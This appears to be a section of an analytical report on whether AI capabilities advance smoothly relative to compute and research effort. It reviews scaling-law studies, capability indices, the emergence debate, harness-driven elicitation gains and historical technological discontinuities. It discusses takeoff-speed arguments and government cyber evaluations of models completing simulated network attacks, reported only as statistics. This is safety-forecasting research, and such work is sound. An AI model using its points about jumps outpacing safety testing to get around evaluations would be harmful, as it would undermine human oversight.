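Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, trained nothing. They collected the scores of 77 existing models, from 21 families, on eight benchmarks, and used principal component analysis to look for common factors. One factor, close to a weighted average of all eight scores, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three factors together for about 97%. Within each family the main factor rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and across families the data span about five orders of magnitude. In symbols, for a model of family $f$,

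$$S \approx \theta_f \log F + \nu_f.$$

Ruan and colleagues then re-examined four BIG-Bench tasks: subtraction, multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Earlier researchers had called these tasks emergent, meaning that scores had stayed flat as models grew and then risen sharply. With many more models on the graph, the rises were smooth S-curves, and they could often be forecast from weaker models that scored only slightly above chance. The team also published forecasts in May 2024, which held up when they checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

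This is good evidence that something like general competence exists and grows steadily within a recipe. It is weaker evidence about jumps between recipes. The constants $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ are specific to each model family, so a laboratory that changes its data or methods starts a new line, and the old line doesn't guarantee where the new one will fall. Ruan and colleagues made good forecasts of the four tasks across families using a model's scores on other benchmarks, but a developer has those scores only after training the model. Their forecasts from training compute alone were much worse. Predicting one capability from another is useful, but the approximate continuity assumption requires predicting capability from inputs such as compute and research effort.

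### What studies since 2025 have found

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) sorted all 46 tasks in Gadre and colleagues' data by the shape of their scaling curves. Only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, performance worsened with scale, rose and fell, varied noisily, showed no trend or jumped abruptly. Small changes in set-up also affected the results. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, followed a clean trend in one laboratory's experiments but rose and fell in another's. Changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which training data looked better.

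These results are compatible with the smooth average, since the 46 tasks include the 29 that Gadre and colleagues had excluded. But they limit how much a developer worried about one particular skill can learn from the average.

More optimistic results followed. A team at Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and fitted accuracy $Q$ directly to compute:

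$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{F^{\alpha}}.$$

They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and predicted the results of runs that used up to 6.7 times more compute than any in the fit. On twelve benchmarks the forecasts missed by 2 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 on the worst, a set of school mathematics problems. They fitted the curve only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, so the method gives little indication of when models will first start to succeed at a task. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, extrapolated the curves with a small neural network instead of a simple formula. Across 66 tasks its average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for standard S-curves. Some of the irregularity that Lourie and colleagues found may therefore be predictable, but too varied for one formula to describe.

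Much of this work depends on the training data staying the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of the field, cites a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss tracks capability across changes of scale, architecture and even tokenizer (the part that cuts text into tokens) when this condition holds. Developers change their data between generations, and much less evidence supports forecasts across that change.

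#### Reinforcement learning

All of those experiments concern pretraining, whereas many of the recent gains came from reinforcement learning afterwards. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of GPU time on finding out whether this stage is predictable too. They measured the pass rate $R$ on mathematics problems that they had kept out of training, and it followed an S-curve:

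$$R(F) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (F_{\text{mid}}/F)^B}.$$

Here $F$ is the compute used for reinforcement learning alone, $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $A$ is the ceiling, $B$ is the steepness, and $F_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half of the possible gain. With $B = 1$, twice $F_{\text{mid}}$ gives two-thirds of the gain and ten times gives 91%. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, extended it to 100,000, and found that the run followed it closely.

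The ceiling, $A$, however, depends on the recipe. Carrying out the arithmetic of the model's last layer at higher precision raised $A$ from 0.52 to 0.61. A curve fitted to the old recipe would not have predicted this gain, which did not come from more compute. Some methods that led at small compute budgets also fell behind at larger ones.

These forecasts also cover only a short range of compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found extrapolation highly reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, and more variable in coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues put OpenAI's increase in reinforcement learning compute from o1 to o3 at more than tenfold, and a doubling is less than a third of that increase on a logarithmic scale. There is little published evidence on how well extrapolation works over increases that large.

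### One number for general capability

Individual benchmarks cover too narrow a range of difficulty to follow progress for long. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this with a version of item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates the ability of the candidates and the difficulty of the questions together. In the model of Ho and colleagues, which the ECI rescales, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $j$ is

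$$\text{score}(m,j) = \sigma\big(a_j (C_m - d_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $d_j$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $a_j$ is the benchmark's slope, which is steep if its questions are all about equally hard. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues find the values that best reproduce 1,324 known scores. Because only the difference between capability and difficulty matters, the zero point is arbitrary, and they set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense.

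Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as a chain of shared tests connects them. However, this method has to reduce capability to a single scale. The statistical model reproduces scores fairly well on benchmarks with plenty of data, but Anthropic's Claude models did better than it predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The results also depend on which benchmarks are included. Mathematics and reasoning are probably over-represented, and splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight.

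The frontier of the index has kept rising. Epoch AI gives 125.8 for GPT-4 (March 2023), 142.3 for o1 (December 2024) and 150 for GPT-5 (August 2025), and its page *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives that model 167. The frontier rose about 9 points a year over the first interval and 16 over the last. Ho and colleagues had already found that the frontier in their own data rose 1.95 times as fast after April 2024. Their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none, although work on other measures points to a similar speed-up.

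The steady climb cannot confirm approximate continuity, because the horizontal axis shows dates rather than compute or research effort. The 2024 bend, for instance, could reflect faster spending or better returns on spending, and outsiders cannot tell which without compute figures for the closed models.

A frontier series also combines models from different laboratories. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, a gap equal to a full year of frontier progress, although the releases were about six months apart. Other models scored between the two, and GPT-5 was only 0.14 above OpenAI's own o3. The size of GPT-5's step therefore depends on which model one treats as its predecessor.

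### The same models on different scales

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures capability by timing skilled people on a range of tasks and fitting a curve for a model's chance of success against the time people take. The model's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. A later correction cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

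Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's earlier measurements and found a close relationship ($R^2 = 0.85$):

$$\text{horizon in minutes} \approx e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}.$$

The table below applies this formula to six of their models. It adds two invented tests, both with a slope of 8, with difficulties of 2.3 and 1.2.

| Model | Capability score | Implied time horizon | Hard test | Easy test |
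|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 0% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 7 minutes | 1% | 99% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 15 minutes | 7% | 100% |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 minutes | 46% | 100% |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 94% | 100% |

Across the six models in the table, the capability score rises in moderate steps and the horizon grows exponentially. The hard-test score barely changes for three models, then rises from 7% to 84% over two releases. Someone who had only the easy-test scores would conclude that progress had stopped.

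Fogelson and colleagues explain where such differences come from. Suppose that a task consists of $n$ steps and that a model fails each step with probability $\epsilon$, independently of the others. The longest task that it completes half the time has

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-\epsilon)} \approx \frac{0.69}{\epsilon}$$

steps. A model that gets 99% of steps right can manage about 69 of them, and one that gets 99.9% right can manage about 693. On a percentage scale the improvement is less than one point, while on the horizon scale it is tenfold. If errors fall as a power of compute, and compute grows exponentially, the horizon grows exponentially too, without anything dramatic happening in the underlying skill. Real tasks aren't chains of independent steps, since agents notice mistakes and recover, so this is a sketch of the mechanism and no more.

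The same thing happens in games. Once a chess program beats a fixed opponent in nearly every game, its win rate against that opponent can barely rise, but its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, can keep rising long afterward.

### Which scale fits the assumption

No measure of "general capability" is neutral, because it has no natural unit. Fogelson and colleagues argue that the right measure depends on what people value, and give the example of two software engineers. One checks an agent's code every few hours and cares about its accuracy between checks, which has a maximum. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task, and task length has no upper limit. Some dangers resemble a threshold, such as whether a model can reliably guide a novice through a hazardous procedure. For these, the important scale may be the one that rises suddenly, regardless of how a broader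 index changes.

A scale like the ECI's is useful for forecasting because, among models with known training compute, capability on it rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, which is easy to extend. A forecast on the scale can then be converted into whichever units matter, but the conversion magnifies errors. An error of 0.1 on the scale of Ho and colleagues equals about two months of frontier progress. The same error shifts the predicted score on the hard test in the table by nearly 20 percentage points around the middle of the curve, and changes the predicted time horizon by about 45%. A developer could therefore be right that its index is smooth and still be badly surprised by what the next model can do.

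The choice of scale can make a curve look steeper or flatter, but it doesn't change whether a forecast failed. If the next model scores far above what was predicted from the inputs, converting the result into minutes or percentages will not bring it back on trend. It seems most sensible to test the assumption by forecasting on the scale where the trend is straightest and setting the tolerance on the scale where the harm would occur.

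### When the tests run out

A test barely distinguishes between two strong models when their scores are near its ceiling. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Some questions also leak into training data, which raises scores without raising capability. Many benchmarks contain faulty questions, so the true ceiling may be below 100%, and a model can appear to have room to improve on the test when it has none.

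Harder tests make progress measurable again only gradually. When a benchmark is new, most models score close to zero on it, and Ho and colleagues think their method then overestimates its difficulty. If so, the first model to do well on it will seem more capable than it is, and the index may show a jump that shrinks as more data are added.

A test can stop being useful soon after its release. When FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. The technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. Similarly, METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite of tasks.

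Benchmark saturation can hide a jump in capability as well as imitate one. Once a model is at the ceiling of every test it takes, its scores give only a lower bound on its capability, and a slightly better successor would score about the same as a far better one.

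## Sudden gains on single tasks

Emergence is a pattern in which the score on a task stays flat as models grow and then rises sharply. Simple arithmetic explains much of this pattern, which looks like direct evidence against approximate continuity.

### Why long tasks flip from failure to success

If a model gets each of $k$ steps right with probability $p$, and one mistake ruins the whole attempt, its chance of success is

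$$P(\text{success}) = p^k.$$

The table shows this for a 32-step task, along with the average number of steps the model completes before its first mistake, $p(1-p^k)/(1-p)$.

| Success per step | Completes all 32 steps | Average steps before first mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 98% | 52% | 23.3 |
| 99% | 72% | 27.2 |

Raising the per-step success rate from 95% to 98% would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but it nearly triples the completion rate. At lower per-step success rates, the completion rate gives almost no information. A model that gets 80% of steps right would finish about once in 1,300 attempts, and one that gets 60% right would finish about once in 13 million. A tester who gave each model ten attempts would almost certainly record zero for both, then see what looked like a sudden breakthrough some generations later.

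The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Claude Mythos Preview completed 22. Mythos Preview also finished the whole attack in 3 of its 10 attempts, which no model had done before. The rate of finished attacks therefore rose from zero to 30% in one release, while the average number of steps rose by six. According to the independent analysis *How good is Mythos?*, Opus 4.6 had already reached step 28 in its best attempt.

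The formula gives a rough idea of how small the underlying change could have been. Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps corresponds to about 95.3% success per step, and Mythos Preview's average of 22 to about 97.6%, which would mean Mythos Preview made about half as many mistakes per step. The formula also predicts that Opus 4.6 would finish about 21% of the time and Mythos Preview about 46%. Both predictions are too high. With only ten attempts, luck could explain some of the shortfall, but the formula also misrepresents how such tasks work.

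Real steps aren't equally hard. If a few difficult ones come near the end, a model could complete a respectable number of steps on average but hardly ever finish. A mistake also doesn't end an attempt, since the model can try again until it runs out of tokens. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt and found that models were still making progress at that limit, so the completion rate depends on the token budget as well as the model's skill.

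Real steps aren't independent either. Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) with a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number attached, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first word. Yet within 15 turns, the best of this group, a model with 32 billion parameters, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes on later ones, and using a larger model didn't fix this.

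Training models to reason before answering did fix it. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not do even four additions in a single turn, whereas R1, its reasoning version, did more than 100. GPT-5 did over 2,100, about five times as many as the next best model that Sinha and colleagues tested. Gaps this large on one narrow skill don't imply similar gaps in general capability, but they show that $p$ itself can change abruptly when a new training method removes a particular weakness. A sudden rise in the score for a long task therefore doesn't always come from slow improvement in $p$.

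### The emergence debate

The argument over sudden gains began with much smaller models. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it. They collected dozens of examples. On a set of arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, and Google's LaMDA models until about $10^{23}$.

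One example is Word in Context, a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be at fault. Google's PaLM later beat chance with about eight times as much compute and without the significant changes in architecture they had suggested. Before then, nobody could tell from the flat scores whether the skill required a new design or only a bigger model.

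*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) reports that GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit addition problems right, the model with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. The 175-billion-parameter model took roughly 13 times as much compute to train as the 13-billion-parameter one.

How strictly answers are marked affects how abrupt the gain looks. Suppose that each answer has three digits and that the model gets each digit right independently. Scores of 1%, 8% and 80% for whole answers then correspond to 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right. Marking by digit makes the curve much gentler and removes the long flat stretch at the bottom, but the share of correct digits still more than doubles in the last step, and that gain needs explaining.

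Wei and colleagues had already warned that an all-or-nothing score could make gradual gains look like emergence. For six tasks, they found that the probability that models gave to the right answer rose well before the scores did. They still considered the scoring method an incomplete explanation, because abrupt gains also appeared on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right. They also could not use the probabilities to predict the scale at which the scores would rise.

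Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) went further in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that, for a given task and family of models, the jump comes from the researcher's choice of metric and not from a fundamental change in the models. To show this, they rescored the same outputs with different metrics. If the right answer is 4213 and a model writes 4218, it gets no credit under exact match, while edit distance counts one wrong character. With metrics like edit distance, performance rose much more smoothly. Many claims of emergence rested on BIG-Bench, where most of the apparently emergent results used exact match or multiple choice.

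The team also tested the idea in reverse. Nobody had claimed emergence in large vision models, which researchers usually score with more lenient metrics. When Schaeffer applied harsh metrics to a vision model, the same sudden gains appeared, according to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. This is strong evidence that a metric can create a jump by itself, but it doesn't show that metrics created every jump.

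Later work found cases that the explanation doesn't cover. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on two multiple-choice exams, one of them in Chinese. Its measures included two continuous ones, the probability that a model gave to the correct option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. Both stayed flat until the model's pretraining loss fell below a certain level and then improved, as accuracy did.

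A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), disputes the claim that emergence "evaporates" under a different metric, and argues that the statistical rule Schaeffer and colleagues used to identify emergence is debatable. Lourie and colleagues sorted 46 tasks and found that most did not improve predictably. They accept that a new metric sometimes smooths the curve, but cite other work in which gains remained "stubbornly emergent". Hu and colleagues, summarizing the field in 2026, write that performance on individual tasks remains hard to extrapolate even with carefully constructed metrics.

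Some of the disagreement is about what "emergence" means. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), a complexity-science paper, points out that some researchers use the word for sudden jumps in accuracy and others for any ability that developers did not explicitly train. Only the sudden jumps bear on approximate continuity, because a model could acquire an untrained ability gradually, which would surprise its developers without breaking any trend.

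### How large the jumps have been

DeepMind's case for approximate continuity allows for sudden gains on single tasks. Shah and colleagues argue that dramatic ones are rare. On most tasks where researchers had reported emergence, the jump was no more than 50 percentage points. Shah and colleagues also searched the literature for rises from chance to above 90% and found only a few, two of which they describe.

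One of these leaps came on MAWPS, a collection of mathematical word problems, between two GPT-3 models whose training compute differed by more than a factor of ten. The other came with GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect, which describes a good bet that lost or a bad bet that won and asks whether it was worth taking, given the odds. The task's designers entered it in a contest for problems on which larger models did worse, so they had chosen it to show unusual behaviour. OpenAI has not disclosed the training compute for GPT-4 or its predecessor, GPT-3.5, but outside estimates suggest that it rose about tenfold.

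A tenfold rise in compute is a large step, and models trained at two or five times the earlier compute might have shown a smooth curve. When Ruan and colleagues added more models to the graphs of four supposedly emergent tasks, smooth curves did appear. No such series exists for MAWPS or Hindsight Neglect, so a smooth rise on those two tasks is only a reasonable guess. Even if the guess is right, a developer that increases compute tenfold at a time would have little warning of the gain, because it wouldn't have trained the intermediate models.

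The claim that sudden gains are rare also rests on published tests, which can show a jump only on the tasks they measure. Users may find a skill that no benchmark covers.

### The metric that people care about

Shah and colleagues use the metric argument but concede that it isn't clear whether it supports approximate continuity, even if a different metric could have predicted the known cases of emergence. People often care about the abrupt metric, because a system's usefulness depends on the tasks it can finish. A company that wants a working program has little use for one that is 95% correct and crashes. It's also unclear whether anyone can predict the abrupt metric from the smooth one. Researchers may find the smooth metric only after they have seen the jump, in which case its smoothness partly reflects hindsight.

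This seems right, and it changes what the work of Schaeffer and colleagues can establish. Their result concerns what happened inside the models, where there may have been little or no sudden change. A safety plan needs a forecast of what the models will be able to do. To make one, forecasters have to choose the smooth metric in advance and convert its trend into a probability of completing the task, and the conversion magnifies any error. For a 32-step task, if the forecast is 96.5% success per step, give or take 1.5 percentage points, the predicted completion rate ranges from 19% to 52%.

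Sudden gains are easier to anticipate on AISI's network test than on most tasks, because it counts completed steps and so gave testers a graded measure before any model reached the end. Someone who saw Opus 4.6 average 16 steps and once reach 28 could have warned that a complete run might be close, but could hardly have predicted which release would achieve it or how often that model would succeed. Many tasks lack a graded measure. Shah and colleagues give the example of writing code that passes its tests, for which there is no straightforward smooth substitute.

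Another way to get early warning is to run the original test many more times, so that a success rate of one in a thousand can be distinguished from zero. This works well for questions that take few tokens to answer. But for the model that gets each of 32 steps right 80% of the time, a tester would need nearly 3,800 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one success, or about 380 billion tokens at 100 million per attempt. Long tasks are therefore the most likely to show abrupt gains and also need the most compute to monitor this way.

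### Gains from elicitation

A score can also jump because of better elicitation, which means drawing more performance from an existing model through prompts, tools, surrounding software or light further training. This usually takes a small fraction of the resources used in the original training run. Academic studies of emergence tend to hold elicitation fixed to isolate the effect of scale, so they leave out this source of jumps.

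The clearest recent examples involve ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. A model gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how efficiently it acts compared with people. The model plays through a harness, a program that shows it the game's state and passes its moves to the game.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's investigation into the poor results of its model GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to interpret the game afresh. Once the record grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the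 model produced about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but it uses the same two settings in its own products, so the higher figure is probably closer to what its customers get.

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, showed an even larger effect. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports results from two harnesses on the same day. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets the model carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

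| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's best scores were 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the adapter, a difference of 37 points with no new training, and the higher score cost less (about $19,000 against $26,000). TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort on the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort on the Standard harness by 34 points. Many reports nevertheless compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The proper comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on the same harness, which is still a gain of 55 points, and ARC Prize calls Astra a "noticeable step-function change" in what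 frontier models can do. Outsiders don't have figures for the compute and research effort that went into either model, so they can't say whether the gain was out of proportion to those inputs.

Elicitation makes the meaning of "capability" ambiguous. If it means the score under a fixed harness, Astra's capability was 62.7% and switching harness didn't change it. If it means the best that anyone can get from the model, 62.7% was an underestimate, and a few days of engineering can raise the known capability by more than a generation of training might. Safety depends on the second meaning, because users don't have to use the tester's harness. Shah and colleagues worry most about a method discovered outside the laboratory that works through ordinary access to the model. Many users could then gain at once a capability that the model hadn't shown when it passed its safety tests.

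Some elicitation methods also help only above a certain scale. Wei and colleagues found that asking a model to write out its reasoning beat ordinary prompting only above about $10^{23}$ FLOP of training compute. Fine-tuning on instructions hurt models trained with $7 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP or less, and helped at $10^{23}$ FLOP. A developer who tried such a method on a small model would have had good reason to drop it. However, Shah and colleagues observe that average performance with written-out reasoning rises smoothly with scale. If so, the threshold is the point where two smooth curves cross, and a developer who always uses the better method will see the slope change there without a sudden jump. Performance jumps when someone discovers the method late, after models have grown well past the crossing.

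Modest further training can have a similar effect. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step test in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, without a new model release. Anthropic hasn't published what the newer version cost to train, so we don't know whether the gain was cheap.

### Whether narrow jumps threaten the general claim

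*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* compares single skills to daily weather and general capability to seasonal averages, which vary far less. The comparison holds if sudden gains on different tasks are independent. They might not be, because every long task depends on the reliability of single steps, and an improvement in that reliability could push many tasks past their thresholds at the same time.

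But tasks of different lengths reach their thresholds at different failure rates. A model completes a 10-step task half the time when it fails about 6.7% of steps. For 32 steps the failure rate has to fall to 2.1%, and for 100 steps to 0.7%. The average score on a benchmark with tasks of many lengths will therefore rise gradually as errors decline, although success on each task rises quite sharply. The average would jump if the failure rate dropped tenfold in one generation, or if most of the tasks that mattered were about equally long.

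DeepMind also expects weaker skills to limit what a leap in one skill can do, but how much depends on how weak they are. Suppose a real project needs five skills and succeeds only if the model manages all five. The model has a 10% chance of managing the first, and a new release raises this to 95%.

| Reliability of the other four skills | Project succeeds before the leap | Project succeeds after the leap |
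|---|---|---|
| 60% each | 1% | 12% |
| 95% each | 8% | 77% |

After the leap, a system with four mediocre skills still fails seven times in eight, while one with four strong skills goes from nearly always failing to usually succeeding. The protection DeepMind describes therefore exists for models with many weaknesses, but it shrinks as those weaknesses disappear. Past experience of harmless narrow jumps comes mostly from models with many weaknesses, so it is a poor guide to jumps in models with few.

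The forum comment *takes on takeoff* distinguishes between a model that crosses a threshold by doing more of what it already did and one in which a different kind of cognition suddenly starts to work. Either could produce the same leap on a benchmark. Some properties that researchers relied on to keep earlier models safe may still hold in the first case, but there is less reason to expect that in the second.

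Some narrow skills are also dangerous with little help from other skills, or when a person supplies what the model lacks. An attacker who can plan but can't write the necessary software needs only the software from the model. The danger then depends on what the person and the model can't do together, which a benchmark of the model's general capability doesn't measure.

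## Whether research breakthroughs cause jumps

A developer can raise compute by 10% or by a factor of ten, and can test its models as often as it likes along the way, but it can't choose how much a new idea will improve them. If a single result from ordinary research could suddenly multiply what AI systems can do, capability would jump relative to inputs however cautiously developers raised compute.

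### Why heavily funded research might be smooth anyway

Research on a modern AI system splits into many subproblems, such as cleaning data, designing rewards and keeping thousands of chips busy. Progress on one helps little while the others lag. Suppose the cost of reaching some level of capability divides equally among ten subproblems, and a breakthrough cuts one share a hundredfold. The total cost falls by only 9.9%, because the other nine shares are unchanged.

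Once nine of the ten teams have had such a year, however, the tenth breakthrough cuts the remaining cost elevenfold at once. The argument therefore needs a reason why no subproblem would stay so far behind the rest. One reason is that solving even part of a subproblem that holds back everything else is worth a lot of money, so a rich field puts people to work on it early, assuming they know which one it is.

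Many small, independent gains also average out. Say a laboratory tries 100 ideas a year, each with a one-in-five chance of making training 5% more efficient. In about three years out of four, between 16 and 24 of the ideas will work, and efficiency will rise by a factor of between 2.2 and 3.2. If the same average progress came instead from rare ideas that each raised efficiency tenfold, one would come about every 2.4 years, and about two years in three would have no gains.

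The history of language-model methods doesn't fit either view neatly. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gain they could measure to two changes, but the benefit of the larger one, the switch to the Transformer, grew gradually as compute increased.

Historical evidence provides only modest support for the subproblem argument. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) thought it intuitive that technologies with more parts would progress more smoothly, but the eight trends in basic physics that she and her colleagues had examined were not especially jumpy. She also doubted that narrow jumps always average out in a broader measure. For example, steady progress in rocket altitude abruptly changes the trend in the overall altitude record once rockets pass the old record.

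#### Slightly worse versions

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will usually build the worse version first. In his view, a slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would already transform the world. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten post about his long dispute with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

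Yudkowsky objected that a precursor can contain nearly all of the ideas and have almost none of the effect. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency used 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and handled 10% as many transactions. He and Christiano seem to mean different things by "slightly worse". Yudkowsky is thinking of a design with one part missing, which may not work at all. Christiano's argument requires a system that does the job slightly less well, and such systems tend to exist when many people are competing to do the job and partial success is rewarded.

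AI Impacts adds an economic argument. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres a second, and current guns fire them at 100, manufacturers would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed would jump, but buyers would get a far better gun at a far higher price, so value for money would hardly change. In terms of approximate continuity, capability and inputs would jump together. AI Impacts calls this a theoretical argument and does not know how well the evidence supports it.

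### What other technologies did

To find out how often jumps happen, Grace's group studied 38 technological trends, from the size of ships to the strength of chess programs, in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020). The researchers collected suggestions of abrupt progress, chose a measure for each, and looked for data. At each data point, they extended the earlier trend and counted how many years early the new value had come. In their example, a quantity that had been growing by 2 units a year stood at 600 five years ago, and a new development takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in 5, a discontinuity of 95 years.

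A discontinuity counted as large if it was worth at least a century of progress at the earlier rate, and as robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation of it would have reached the new point. Ten events met both criteria.

| Event | What improved | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| Steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | about 400 |
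| First transatlantic telegraph (1858) | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph (1866) | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun (1918) | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight (1919) | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
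| Nuclear weapons (1945) | Explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile (1957) | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| Superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ (1987) | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

These figures depend on which curve the researchers extended. If ship sizes were following a hyperbola, which fits the earlier warships better than a straight line or an exponential, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early.

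The group's pages also give different totals, mostly because they count different things. The ten events produced 14 large, robust discontinuities, since one event can disrupt several trends. Counting smaller and less certain cases raises the total to 88 discontinuities from 63 events. Twelve trends (32%) had a large, robust discontinuity, and 20 (53%) had a discontinuity of at least ten years. Grace's post puts the number of trends at 37 in one place and 38 in another.

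AI Impacts' later work weakened one premise of its case against a jump near AGI. When it judged such a jump unlikely, it cited an "extremely low base rate" for all technologies, having verified around five jumps of more than ten years' progress. Its finished investigation found fifteen robust ones. Grace wrote afterwards that jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

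#### How selection affects the base rate

AI Impacts picked trends because they looked likely to contain jumps, so its 32% is at best a loose upper bound for technology in general. Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this selection effect by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not.

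He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the list. He guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gave him 4 in 50, or roughly 10%. For a technology that does have such a jump, he put the chance at about 1% in any given year. He relied on quick reading and personal judgement instead of measurement, and he suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many. For AI he raised the 10% to about 30%, but said he had no principled way of doing so.

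Neither base rate transfers easily to AI, because the threshold of ten years of progress is so coarse that a much smaller jump could make a safety plan fail. AI Impacts found no jump that large in computer chess, or in image recognition when the neural network AlexNet won a contest in 2012. But at the pace of 2023 and 2024, ten years of progress would be about 90 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, more than twice the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra.

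### Jumps in time and jumps in inputs

A bigger problem is that AI Impacts measured its jumps in years, whereas approximate continuity is about progress relative to inputs such as compute and research effort. In a discussion of Sempere's estimate, a commenter recalled that several of AI Impacts' discontinuities had followed jumps in investment. Discontinuities of that kind would not violate the assumption.

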